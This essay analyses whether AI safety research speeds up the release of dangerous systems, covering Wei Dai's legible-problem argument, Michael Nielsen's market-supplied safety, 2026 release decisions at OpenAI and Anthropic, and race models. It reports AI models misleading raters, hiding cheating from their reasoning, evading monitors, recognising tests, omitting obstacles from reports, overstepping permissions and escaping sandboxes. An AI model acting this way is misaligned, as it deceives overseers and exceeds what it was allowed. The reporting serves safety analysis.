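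The practical experience that Christiano valued also helped improve capabilities. Today's reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on text, and companies first learned to do this with large language models through RLHF. DeepSeek's training method for R1 is a simplified relative of the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF. In 2023, before any company had released such a reasoning model, Habryka and Christiano were estimating the effect of extra investment, so their figures don't include this contribution. Other researchers would surely have worked out the method eventually, perhaps quickly, given how simple DeepSeek's rewards were. But if RLHF brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, that could have sped up AI more than the extra investment did.

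## Does fixing the visible safety problems bring dangerous systems sooner?

RLHF probably sped up AI by helping to make a product that people wanted. A safety method can also speed up AI more directly, by removing a company's reason to delay a release. Suppose a developer holds back a model because it would help terrorists make weapons. If researchers fix this problem, the developer can then release the model with its other faults, including any that nobody at the company has noticed.

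### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, generalized this worry. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government officials can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or let others release it, while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that for people trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work on capabilities.

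The legible problems he mentions include AIs that help with terrorism or say they want to wipe out humanity. He deliberately gave no example of an illegible problem, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it, but so many people asked for one that he later published a list. A commenter suggested gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their societies as AI takes over their work, even if every AI does what its operator wants. Some researchers find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once AI does what people intend, so a problem can be legible to some researchers but not others.

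Suppose a company will be able to build a very powerful AI in year 5. Researchers will solve a visible problem with it in year 8 and a hidden one in year 12. If the company's leaders wait for the visible problem to be solved, they release the AI in year 8, and people live with the hidden problem for four years. If the leaders don't wait, they release it in year 5. The table shows how many years each problem remains unsolved after release.

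| What researchers do | Hidden problem, if leaders wait | Hidden problem, if leaders don't wait | Visible problem, if leaders don't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Solve the visible problem two years sooner | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Solve the hidden problem two years sooner | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Make leaders see the hidden problem | 0 | 7 | 3 |

If leaders wait, solving the visible problem sooner adds two dangerous years. Researchers then help most by making the hidden problem visible, because the company waits until year 12. Dai says this is almost as good as solving the hidden problem, and more important than working directly on either kind of problem. If leaders don't wait, following his advice achieves nothing, and solving the visible problem sooner is good.

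Nobody knows which kind of leaders there will be. Let $p$ be the chance that they wait, and suppose a year with the hidden problem is $h$ times as bad as a year with the visible one. Solving the visible problem two years sooner then does harm on average if

$$2ph > 2(1-p), \quad \text{i.e. if} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+h}$$

If the two problems are equally bad, the work is harmful only if leaders are more likely than not to wait. If the hidden problem is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of waiting is enough to cancel the benefit. Dai's conclusion can therefore hold even if company leaders probably won't wait, but only for someone confident that the hidden problems are much worse. One commenter lacked that confidence, suspecting that researchers have neglected many of these problems for good reason and that Dai's advice could draw scarce talent away from urgent work.

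### Would leaders wait?

The same commenter called Dai's premise "the halt assumption" and gave a counterexample. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. The contract is weak evidence, since the Pentagon made similar deals with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI around the same time and had probably been negotiating for months. The stronger evidence is that xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the incident.

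Other commenters expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they saw a 20% chance of catastrophe. One pointed out that software companies have rushed releases ever since they began running their products on servers, because they can let users find the faults and then fix them.

Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "likely to hold up a release". That makes the claim much narrower, because a problem can be obvious to everyone without holding up a release, and working on it then doesn't bring dangerous AI sooner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work at Anthropic is a good example. Dai came up with his argument while trying to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining the company, despite having long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. A commenter replied that a mediocre document describing how a model should behave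 would never lead Anthropic to delay the model, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

Another commenter defended the premise by saying that current models aren't very dangerous, so companies' willingness to release them with known faults is weak evidence of what they will do later. That is a fair point, but it also means that a company that delays a model now, when it loses fairly little by waiting, may not delay one when the stakes and profits are far higher.

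One reply reversed Dai's advice. On this view, leaders already understand that alignment is unsolved, but ignore it because of money, power and the arms race. They need a solution that requires little sacrifice, and would "magically understand alignment overnight" if they had one. This repeats the hopeful argument for negative alignment taxes. Both this argument and Dai's can be right about different problems, because leaders may ignore one danger because fixing it requires too much sacrifice, and another because they have never understood it.

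### Easy problems before hard ones

Dai expected others to reply, based on Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, that researchers may have to align current models before they can align systems too capable for people to judge. He questioned how promising existing approaches to that harder problem are, and asked whether some even less legible problems would be safer to work on.

A commenter made a more general version of the reply, arguing that safety work may be most valuable just before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can produce the problems in a laboratory and test solutions. Being able to do this will make the problems both legible and easier to solve. Dai's claim assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, but in practice legible problems are more tractable. In the invented example, a small team might be able to make two years' progress on the visible problem,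 while nobody might be able to make that much on the hidden one.

Failed work on a visible problem can also delay dangerous systems. Another commenter noted that if researchers keep trying to stop jailbreaks and attackers keep getting through, the results support more cautious policy. Dai's argument applies to work that succeeds or seems to succeed.

One commenter traced the core of Dai's idea to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, about choosing problems that AI companies aren't yet working on. Much of the disagreement is over whether hidden problems will become visible in time by themselves. People who work on present-day models tend to expect the important problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they want to have solutions ready. Dai is much more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems such as which values an AI should have.

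He therefore also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for campaigning against building superintelligence mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how to align it. An alignment breakthrough would remove the public's reason to hold back, although other dangers would remain. This is a good warning for campaigners, but the institute might reasonably answer that people can absorb only a few reasons at once.

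### Should anyone avoid making things better?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's view but was suspicious of the form of the argument, which is that we shouldn't improve something because other people will respond badly. He said the usual reply is that "good things are good", and a more careful one is to deal with the bad response instead of giving up the improvement. He didn't fully endorse either reply. But without some limit of this kind, the same reasoning would count against better security, more accurate medical advice and almost anything else that makes an AI worth using.

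Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form. Wentworth thought that case more direct, because the researcher is building the dangerous thing. Dai pointed out that theoretical capabilities work is less direct, and that even a more capable AI does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Dai seems right that there's no sharp line between the two cases. The choice depends on how likely the bad response is and how much harm it would do, compared with the harm the improvement prevents. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicides has a fairly certain benefit and a small, speculative effect on when superintelligence arrives.

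Wentworth had a different worry, that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example is RLHF. He didn't explain the mechanism in his comment, but a plausible one is that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the raters. Training can remove a model's visible faults or teach the model to hide them, and raters give both results the same score.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. OpenAI's model that cheated on programming tasks learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning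 when researchers penalised it for thinking about cheating.

This worry doesn't depend on the halt assumption. A fix that makes a model's remaining faults harder to find does harm even if it doesn't change the release date. The worry also leads to more practical advice than Dai's argument. Researchers can work on a visible problem but should check whether their method removes the problem or only its signs.

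### Market-supplied safety

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, also argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work is counterproductive, but his reasons have little to do with what company leaders can see. He thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, is the power it gives, no matter who controls it.

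Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits and tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, partly because they were hard to carry out.

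Nielsen calls a cheap and easy technology that could kill most of humanity a "recipe for ruin". An aligned ASI would refuse to help anyone make one, but if such a recipe exists, that refusal won't keep it from everyone. Armies, open-source developers and people who dislike restrictions will want systems that refuse less, and they can build them with many of the same techniques used to align AI. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. A group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful in obtaining pandemic viruses.

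Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Customers, governments and the media want AIs that are polite and controllable, so companies pay for alignment research and spend more on it as they grow. The market doesn't fund defences that protect everyone in the same way, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or controlling the machines that make it. Alignment makes powerful systems easier to sell, so they arrive sooner, while these defences fall behind.

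He uses fire to show how expensive such defences can be. In the United States in 2014, fire protection cost about $273 billion and fires caused $55 billion in losses, together about 1.9% of the economy. Society built up this protection over thousands of years, much of it in the design of buildings, and safer matches alone would not have been enough.

In the June postscript to his essay, Nielsen answers people who thought he was recommending unaligned AI. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer. A swimmer probably needs it to reach the Olympics, but one who trains nothing else will become a worse swimmer. He thinks it almost never makes sense for someone deciding what to work on now to choose safety work that the market already wants. He recommends work on governance, a pause or slowdown, and defences outside the AI companies.

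Two of Nielsen's claims are in tension. If companies would pay for alignment anyway, an extra alignment researcher neither helps much nor speeds up AI development much. But Nielsen also believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad *more* likely, which requires their work to have made a difference. He can avoid the conflict by saying that early work such as RLHF did the damage and that new recruits now add little. His argument would then be a good reason to work on something else, but only weak evidence that joining an alignment team today is harmful.

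The market also supplies less alignment than Nielsen suggests. Customers often prefer models that flatter them, and they would probably never notice the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found in a model that had learned to cheat. Research on such problems passes Nielsen's test because customers don't demand it. The test is therefore more useful for choosing between alignment projects than for rejecting them all.

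Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if a single ASI ends up dominating the world, almost everything depends on whether that system is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and a part that attracts plenty of people. He also thinks that alignment work has probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that only one will dominate. A commenter on Nielsen's essay similarly objected that whether people can control ASI matters a great deal for strategy, even if the danger exists either way. The best plan is for companies and countries to coordinate its development if people can control it, but it may be to stop building ASI if they can't.

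Nielsen considers the best reply to be a more optimistic one. Societies usually allow a new technology and deal with its problems as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer, and this time they'll have AI to help. He expects this to work well at first, but thinks AI may improve too fast for institutions to keep up. If he's right, it matters a lot whether safety problems slow AI down at all. There was very little evidence on this when he and Dai were writing, but several cases appeared in 2026.

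### Mythos, Fable and the danger of hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. A review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So the danger was probably real, even if the announcement was also good publicity.

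On June 9, about two months after the restricted launch, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The safeguards probably contributed to the general release. Anthropic had held back the earlier model because people might misuse it, and sending some requests to a weaker model can limit misuse without withholding the stronger model's other abilities. But in those two months, the organisations in Glasswing also had time to repair their software, and competitors kept improving their own models, which gave Anthropic more reason not to wait. Without the safeguards, Anthropic might have waited longer or released a version with weaker protection.

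The case supports the first step of Dai's argument, that a visible problem can delay a release. It only partly fits Nielsen's account, because Anthropic used the delay to strengthen defences outside the company. But Glasswing covered software, and there's no equally quick way to protect people from a new virus.

The delay also applied only to general release, and selected organisations were already using Mythos. One of Dai's critics had pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training, before a model has any customers. A smaller incident of this kind soon happened at OpenAI.

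### OpenAI's summer

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, OpenAI described other incidents with a new model that could work on its own for long periods. The company had paused its internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards so that monitors judged whole sequences of actions. It then turned the failures into tests and trained the model to take fewer actions without permission. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

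This is a small-scale example of Dai's mechanism, because a visible problem stopped the use of a model and safety work allowed it to resume. The case also supports his critics, because the visible failures gave researchers material for better tests.

In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety rules. Under its April 2025 rules, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to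 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said at the launch that it had already isolated its research systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and added an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. Only a small group of trusted testers got access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities.

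Release depended more on safety work here than in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI's written rules made the safeguards a condition of release. Without the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to break its rules, change them or wait. The link is still imperfect, because the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the rules, and can adjust the rules if a competitor is less careful.

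The training pause lasted longer. On October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described resuming frontier training with stronger defences. It had built an offline training environment and used its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways to escape from virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. If the August and October announcements concern the same run, the pause lasted at most about nine weeks after OpenAI announced it, plus any time training had already been paused.

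The launch of GPT-6 Astra also fits Nielsen's idea of market-supplied safety well. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's "most aligned model ever". In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped its limits 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in practice, while Astra never did. OpenAI put this result on the product page and told customers that they could delegate work to Astra with more confidence. The company also reported both fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals, so customers didn't have to choose between them.

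An agent that stays within its limits is safer, and customers will give it longer and more important jobs. The risk per job should fall, but the number of jobs rises, and OpenAI's figures measure only the risk per job.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to follow in October, but on September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the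 bar", as Ray (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This is the clearest case of a leading company giving up a more capable model because of poor results on alignment tests, but it wasn't much of a sacrifice. Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to concentrate on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. Both faults were also bad for business, because a company that uses an agent to write code doesn't want it to misreport its work or connect to unapproved services. OpenAI had also just spent weeks telling customers that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits.

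OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. This suggests OpenAI had largely fixed GPT-6.1's tendency to overstep. Honesty had improved less clearly. In two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions, and released the models.

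Jain had compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, so the standard may roughly be that a new model should be no worse than the last one. If so, that offers limited protection, because a model that is just as likely to misbehave but much more capable would pass despite being more dangerous.

The safety problems clearly explain why the October release didn't happen, but it is hard to say whether better safety work caused the November one. GPT-6.2 presumably had to do better than GPT-6.1 on the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, so some improvement was necessary. However, OpenAI was already working on more capable models in September, and one of them might have come out in November whatever had happened to GPT-6.1.

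OpenAI says delays of this kind are now more common. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, it had also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement would let more problems hold up development, which is what Dai wants. It would also make solving those problems quickly more valuable.

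All these delays lasted only weeks or a few months, but that was partly because people found fixes, so it doesn't limit the harm that safety work can do by ending delays. That harm depends on how long the companies would have waited without a fix. If OpenAI would have kept GPT-6.1's faults out of its products for a year, then fixing them in two months brought the next model forward by ten months. If it would have given up and released a faulty model after three months, the fix saved one month and made the product safer. Dai's argument depends on companies waiting patiently when a solution is slow to arrive, and there was no such case in 2026.

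### Known problems that delayed nothing

Many known safety problems haven't stopped a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing that the model could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning if told to. At launch, OpenAI said this showed the need for methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading such monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to its system card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026.

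Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts and GPT-4o's flattery are older examples, though OpenAI had only hints of the flattery. A teacher who commented on Dai's post had spent years asking Microsoft's image generator for menthol cigarette ads aimed at toddlers, and it had only recently begun to refuse.

OpenAI's researchers understand hidden reasoning very well and have published several papers on it, so these problems weren't illegible in any ordinary sense. But OpenAI has rules for what must happen when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, officials and customers know what a cyberattack is, and a real one had happened in July. No comparable rule stopped OpenAI from releasing a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and customers lose nothing by it today. Understanding a problem therefore isn't enough to make the company delay a release. There usually also has to be a rule, an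 angry customer or a recent embarrassment.

That weakens Dai's case against working on well-understood problems, since many of those problems aren't delaying the release of AI systems. For example, research on monitoring a model's reasoning is unlikely to have made GPT-6 Astra arrive sooner, because OpenAI was willing to release it with worse monitoring.

But it strengthens his worry about what gets through. The decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 relied on alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its standard tests as measures of known risks, supplemented by monitoring and by audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses whether the results carry over to real use and what happens when a model detects that it is being tested. A model can pass a test for overstepping because it has learned to stay within limits or because it has learned to recognise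 the test. This difference matters more the more often a company trains its models to do well on such tests and then releases them based on the results.

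## What do mathematical models of competition predict?

Researchers can use mathematical models to explore how fewer competitors or a better safety method would change competition between AI companies. They can't do this with real events, such as the 2026 release decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made while watching each other. However, the models leave out most of what makes real companies complicated. They give some support to both sides of the argument about negative alignment taxes. If safety makes an AI system better, competitors lose their reason to neglect safety. But if safety work makes fast development less dangerous, competitors may develop faster, and in some models this cancels the whole safety gain.

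### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams gets a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins the race. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

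A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and when $e$ is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by $\varepsilon$, which matters only if it wins, and its chance of that is about $1/n$. No team gains by changing its choice when these two effects balance:

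$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{i.e. when} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

The alignment tax in this model is fixed, because one unit of safety always costs one unit of score. It is easy to vary. Let the score be $c - \lambda s$, so that $\lambda$ is the tax. The same reasoning gives $s = \mu/(\lambda en)$ for a positive tax. With two teams and the numbers above:

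| Tax on safety ($\lambda$) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original model) | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.5 (safety adds speed) | 1 | 0% |

If the tax is negative, more safety makes a team more likely to win and makes its AI more likely to work, so even a completely selfish team chooses full safety. This is the outcome AE Studio hopes for. However, the pressure to skimp on safety already disappears when the tax falls to 0.25, so a low positive tax works just as well in this model. With five teams, the tax would have to fall to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

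The model can't capture the opposite worry, that profitable safety methods bring dangerous systems sooner, because the risk of disaster in the model depends only on how careful the winner is, not on how capable the AI is or when the race ends.

Changing the prize can also weaken the pressure. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the same model a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. They concentrated on the case where teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, the leader chooses safety equal to its lead divided by $e$, because if it chose more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. For example, if $e$ is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3.

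Suppose the teams pledge half the prize, and each thinks that giving the whole prize to those causes would be 40% as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, and $e$ effectively falls to

$$\frac{1 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.625$$

The same leader now chooses a safety level of 0.48. Bova and colleagues found that teams would often gain by joining such a pledge if it took effect only once everyone had signed, and would gain more often in more dangerous races.

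### Spending a safety gain on performance

In a model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors, companies can respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost and share the method with everyone, yet the systems that companies release some years later are just as risky as before.

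One explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. The extra risk people take usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. For companies it may cancel more, because taking extra risk can help them beat their competitors.

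An invented example shows how companies could offset the entire safety gain. Suppose the risk of disaster is $k$ times a system's performance, companies accept a risk of 20%, and nobody can build a system with performance above 1.

| Danger per unit of performance ($k$) | Performance chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

The first breakthrough halves $k$, and companies use it to double performance, so the risk stays at 20%. The second also halves $k$, but companies have reached the limit of what they can build, so the risk falls to 10%.

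A fixed 20% may look arbitrary, but a company that maximises profit can behave in exactly this way. Suppose a system with performance $p$ earns $p^a$ if there is no disaster, and nothing if there is. The average profit is

$$p^a(1 - kp)$$

which is largest when the risk $kp$ equals $a/(1+a)$. The danger $k$ has dropped out, so below the limit the company runs the same risk however good its safety methods are. If $a$ is ¼, doubling performance raises profit by 19% and the company accepts a 20% risk. If competition makes customers so demanding that doubling performance doubles profit, $a$ is 1 and the company accepts 50%. Other profit formulas would make the company give back only part of the gain.

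The result is different for companies that ignore safety. They always build the best system they can, with performance 1, so the two breakthroughs cut their risk from 40% to 20% and then to 10%. Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are *not* safety-conscious. The same pattern appears in Wei Dai's argument about visible problems, where fixing such a problem does the most good if company leaders would have released the system anyway.

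According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety improvement can raise the total risk in this model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. So the model mainly shows that safety work may fail to reduce the risk, which is a weaker claim than Dai's or Michael Nielsen's. Even then, the public gets a system that performs twice as well at the same 20% risk, although the public had no say in whether that risk was acceptable.

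The fixed limit on performance matters a lot for negative alignment taxes, because a method that makes systems both safer and more capable could raise the limit as well as reduce $k$. In the last row of the table, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 would put the risk at 15%, and raising it to 2 would bring the risk back to 20%. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model ignores this possibility. It expects companies at the limit to give back less of the gain in this way than companies well below it.

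### How much of the gain would companies give back?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies risk compensation. The model covers three companies from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. In the main scenario, the companies devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

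Gan then made safety research more productive and let the companies respond:

| Productivity of safety research | Computing spent on capability research | Risk if companies hadn't sped up | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 95% | 32% | 44% |

The companies lost 26% to 34% of the safety gain by going faster. In the last row, they would have sped up further, but the remaining 5% of their computing was reserved for safety.

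These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate what real companies would do. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which is more pessimistic than most researchers, and Gan chose one setting to make the companies spend 50%. But the model is a useful counterexample to the idea that competition must cancel everything safety researchers achieve.

It also shows why the companies go so fast. A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

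$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies and $r$ is the rate at which they discount later profits, 0.25% a month. $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, which Gan sets at 50%, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning. With three companies and a $\kappa$ of 7.5%, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule applied to all of them, a delay wouldn't change who wins, and together they would take into account all the danger they create. The threshold would then be only $r$, or 0.25%.

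Under the best such rule, the period takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%, but capability research almost stops, which is hard to imagine in any industry. A more modest rule that delays everyone by at most 12 months gives a risk of 47%, close to the 44% from doubling the productivity of safety research. Both would be very hard to achieve, so safety research doesn't look like a poor substitute for slowing down in this model.

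### When would two companies slow down together?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). AI poses no risk of disaster up to a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed $g$, between 0 and 1, as safety research progresses. Once the more capable firm's AI passes the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

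Racing means developing at top speed. Pacing means holding capability to what safety work can handle, so firms that have reached the threshold move forward at speed $g$. Until there is a disaster, a firm with capability $A_1$ facing a rival with capability $A_2$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Fudenberg and Koh assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

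The simplest case has a constant hazard $h$ above the threshold, however far above it the firms go. Suppose both firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate $r$. As multiples of their current yearly profit, their future profits are worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + h}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

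$$h \ge (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth in profit that they give up. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.3, $r$ is 0.3, and time is in years:

| Hazard ($h$) | Speed of safety work ($g$) | Hazard needed for pacing to pay | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
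| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

In the first row, both firms do better by pacing, and neither ever faces a disaster. Researchers then find a way to make systems above the threshold less dangerous, which cuts the hazard from 0.12 to 0.05. The firms now do better by racing. If both race for ten years, the chance of a disaster is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, compared with zero when they paced. In the last row, faster safety work makes pacing worthwhile again.

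This result is more worrying than the one from Trager's model because a real safety improvement raises the total risk without any unusual assumptions. But that happens only if the firms were already pacing. If they were already racing, the same improvement cuts the ten-year risk from 70% to 39%. AI companies have mostly been racing, so the second case is more relevant to past safety work. The first would matter more if the companies agreed to slow down.

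The example also separates two kinds of safety research. A better way to contain a system that has escaped control would reduce $h$ and could make companies more willing to take risks. Research that keeps finding solutions as systems become more capable would increase $g$. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher $g$ favours pacing in general, including when the hazard grows as companies move further above the threshold. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with that distance, racing can sustain itself even when safety work is almost as fast as capability research.

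### The temptation to break away

Two firms can also end up racing when both would earn more by pacing. In the simple case, racing sustains itself as long as

$$h \le (1 - g)\alpha$$

This limit contains only $\alpha$, without subtracting $\beta$. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress. If one firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it loses growth and suffers just as much from the rival's progress.

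In the first row of the table, the hazard of 0.12 is above the 0.10 needed for pacing and below the limit of 0.25, so both pacing and racing are stable. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other. If safety work sped up to 0.8 while the hazard stayed at 0.12, the limit would fall to 0.10 and racing would no longer be stable. A firm with a small lead would then gain by staying at the threshold for a while, even if its rival kept going at top speed.

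These results assume that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing, but real companies can develop a model in secret for months. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a model stays hidden for a fixed delay before its release. A firm that breaks away gains a lead during the delay, and its rival can respond only afterwards, by racing too. With the numbers in the first row, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than about eight months. In the last row, where safety work is faster, the limit is about 15 months. Better safety research can therefore give firms more time to detect a rival that has broken away, as well as making pacing more profitable.

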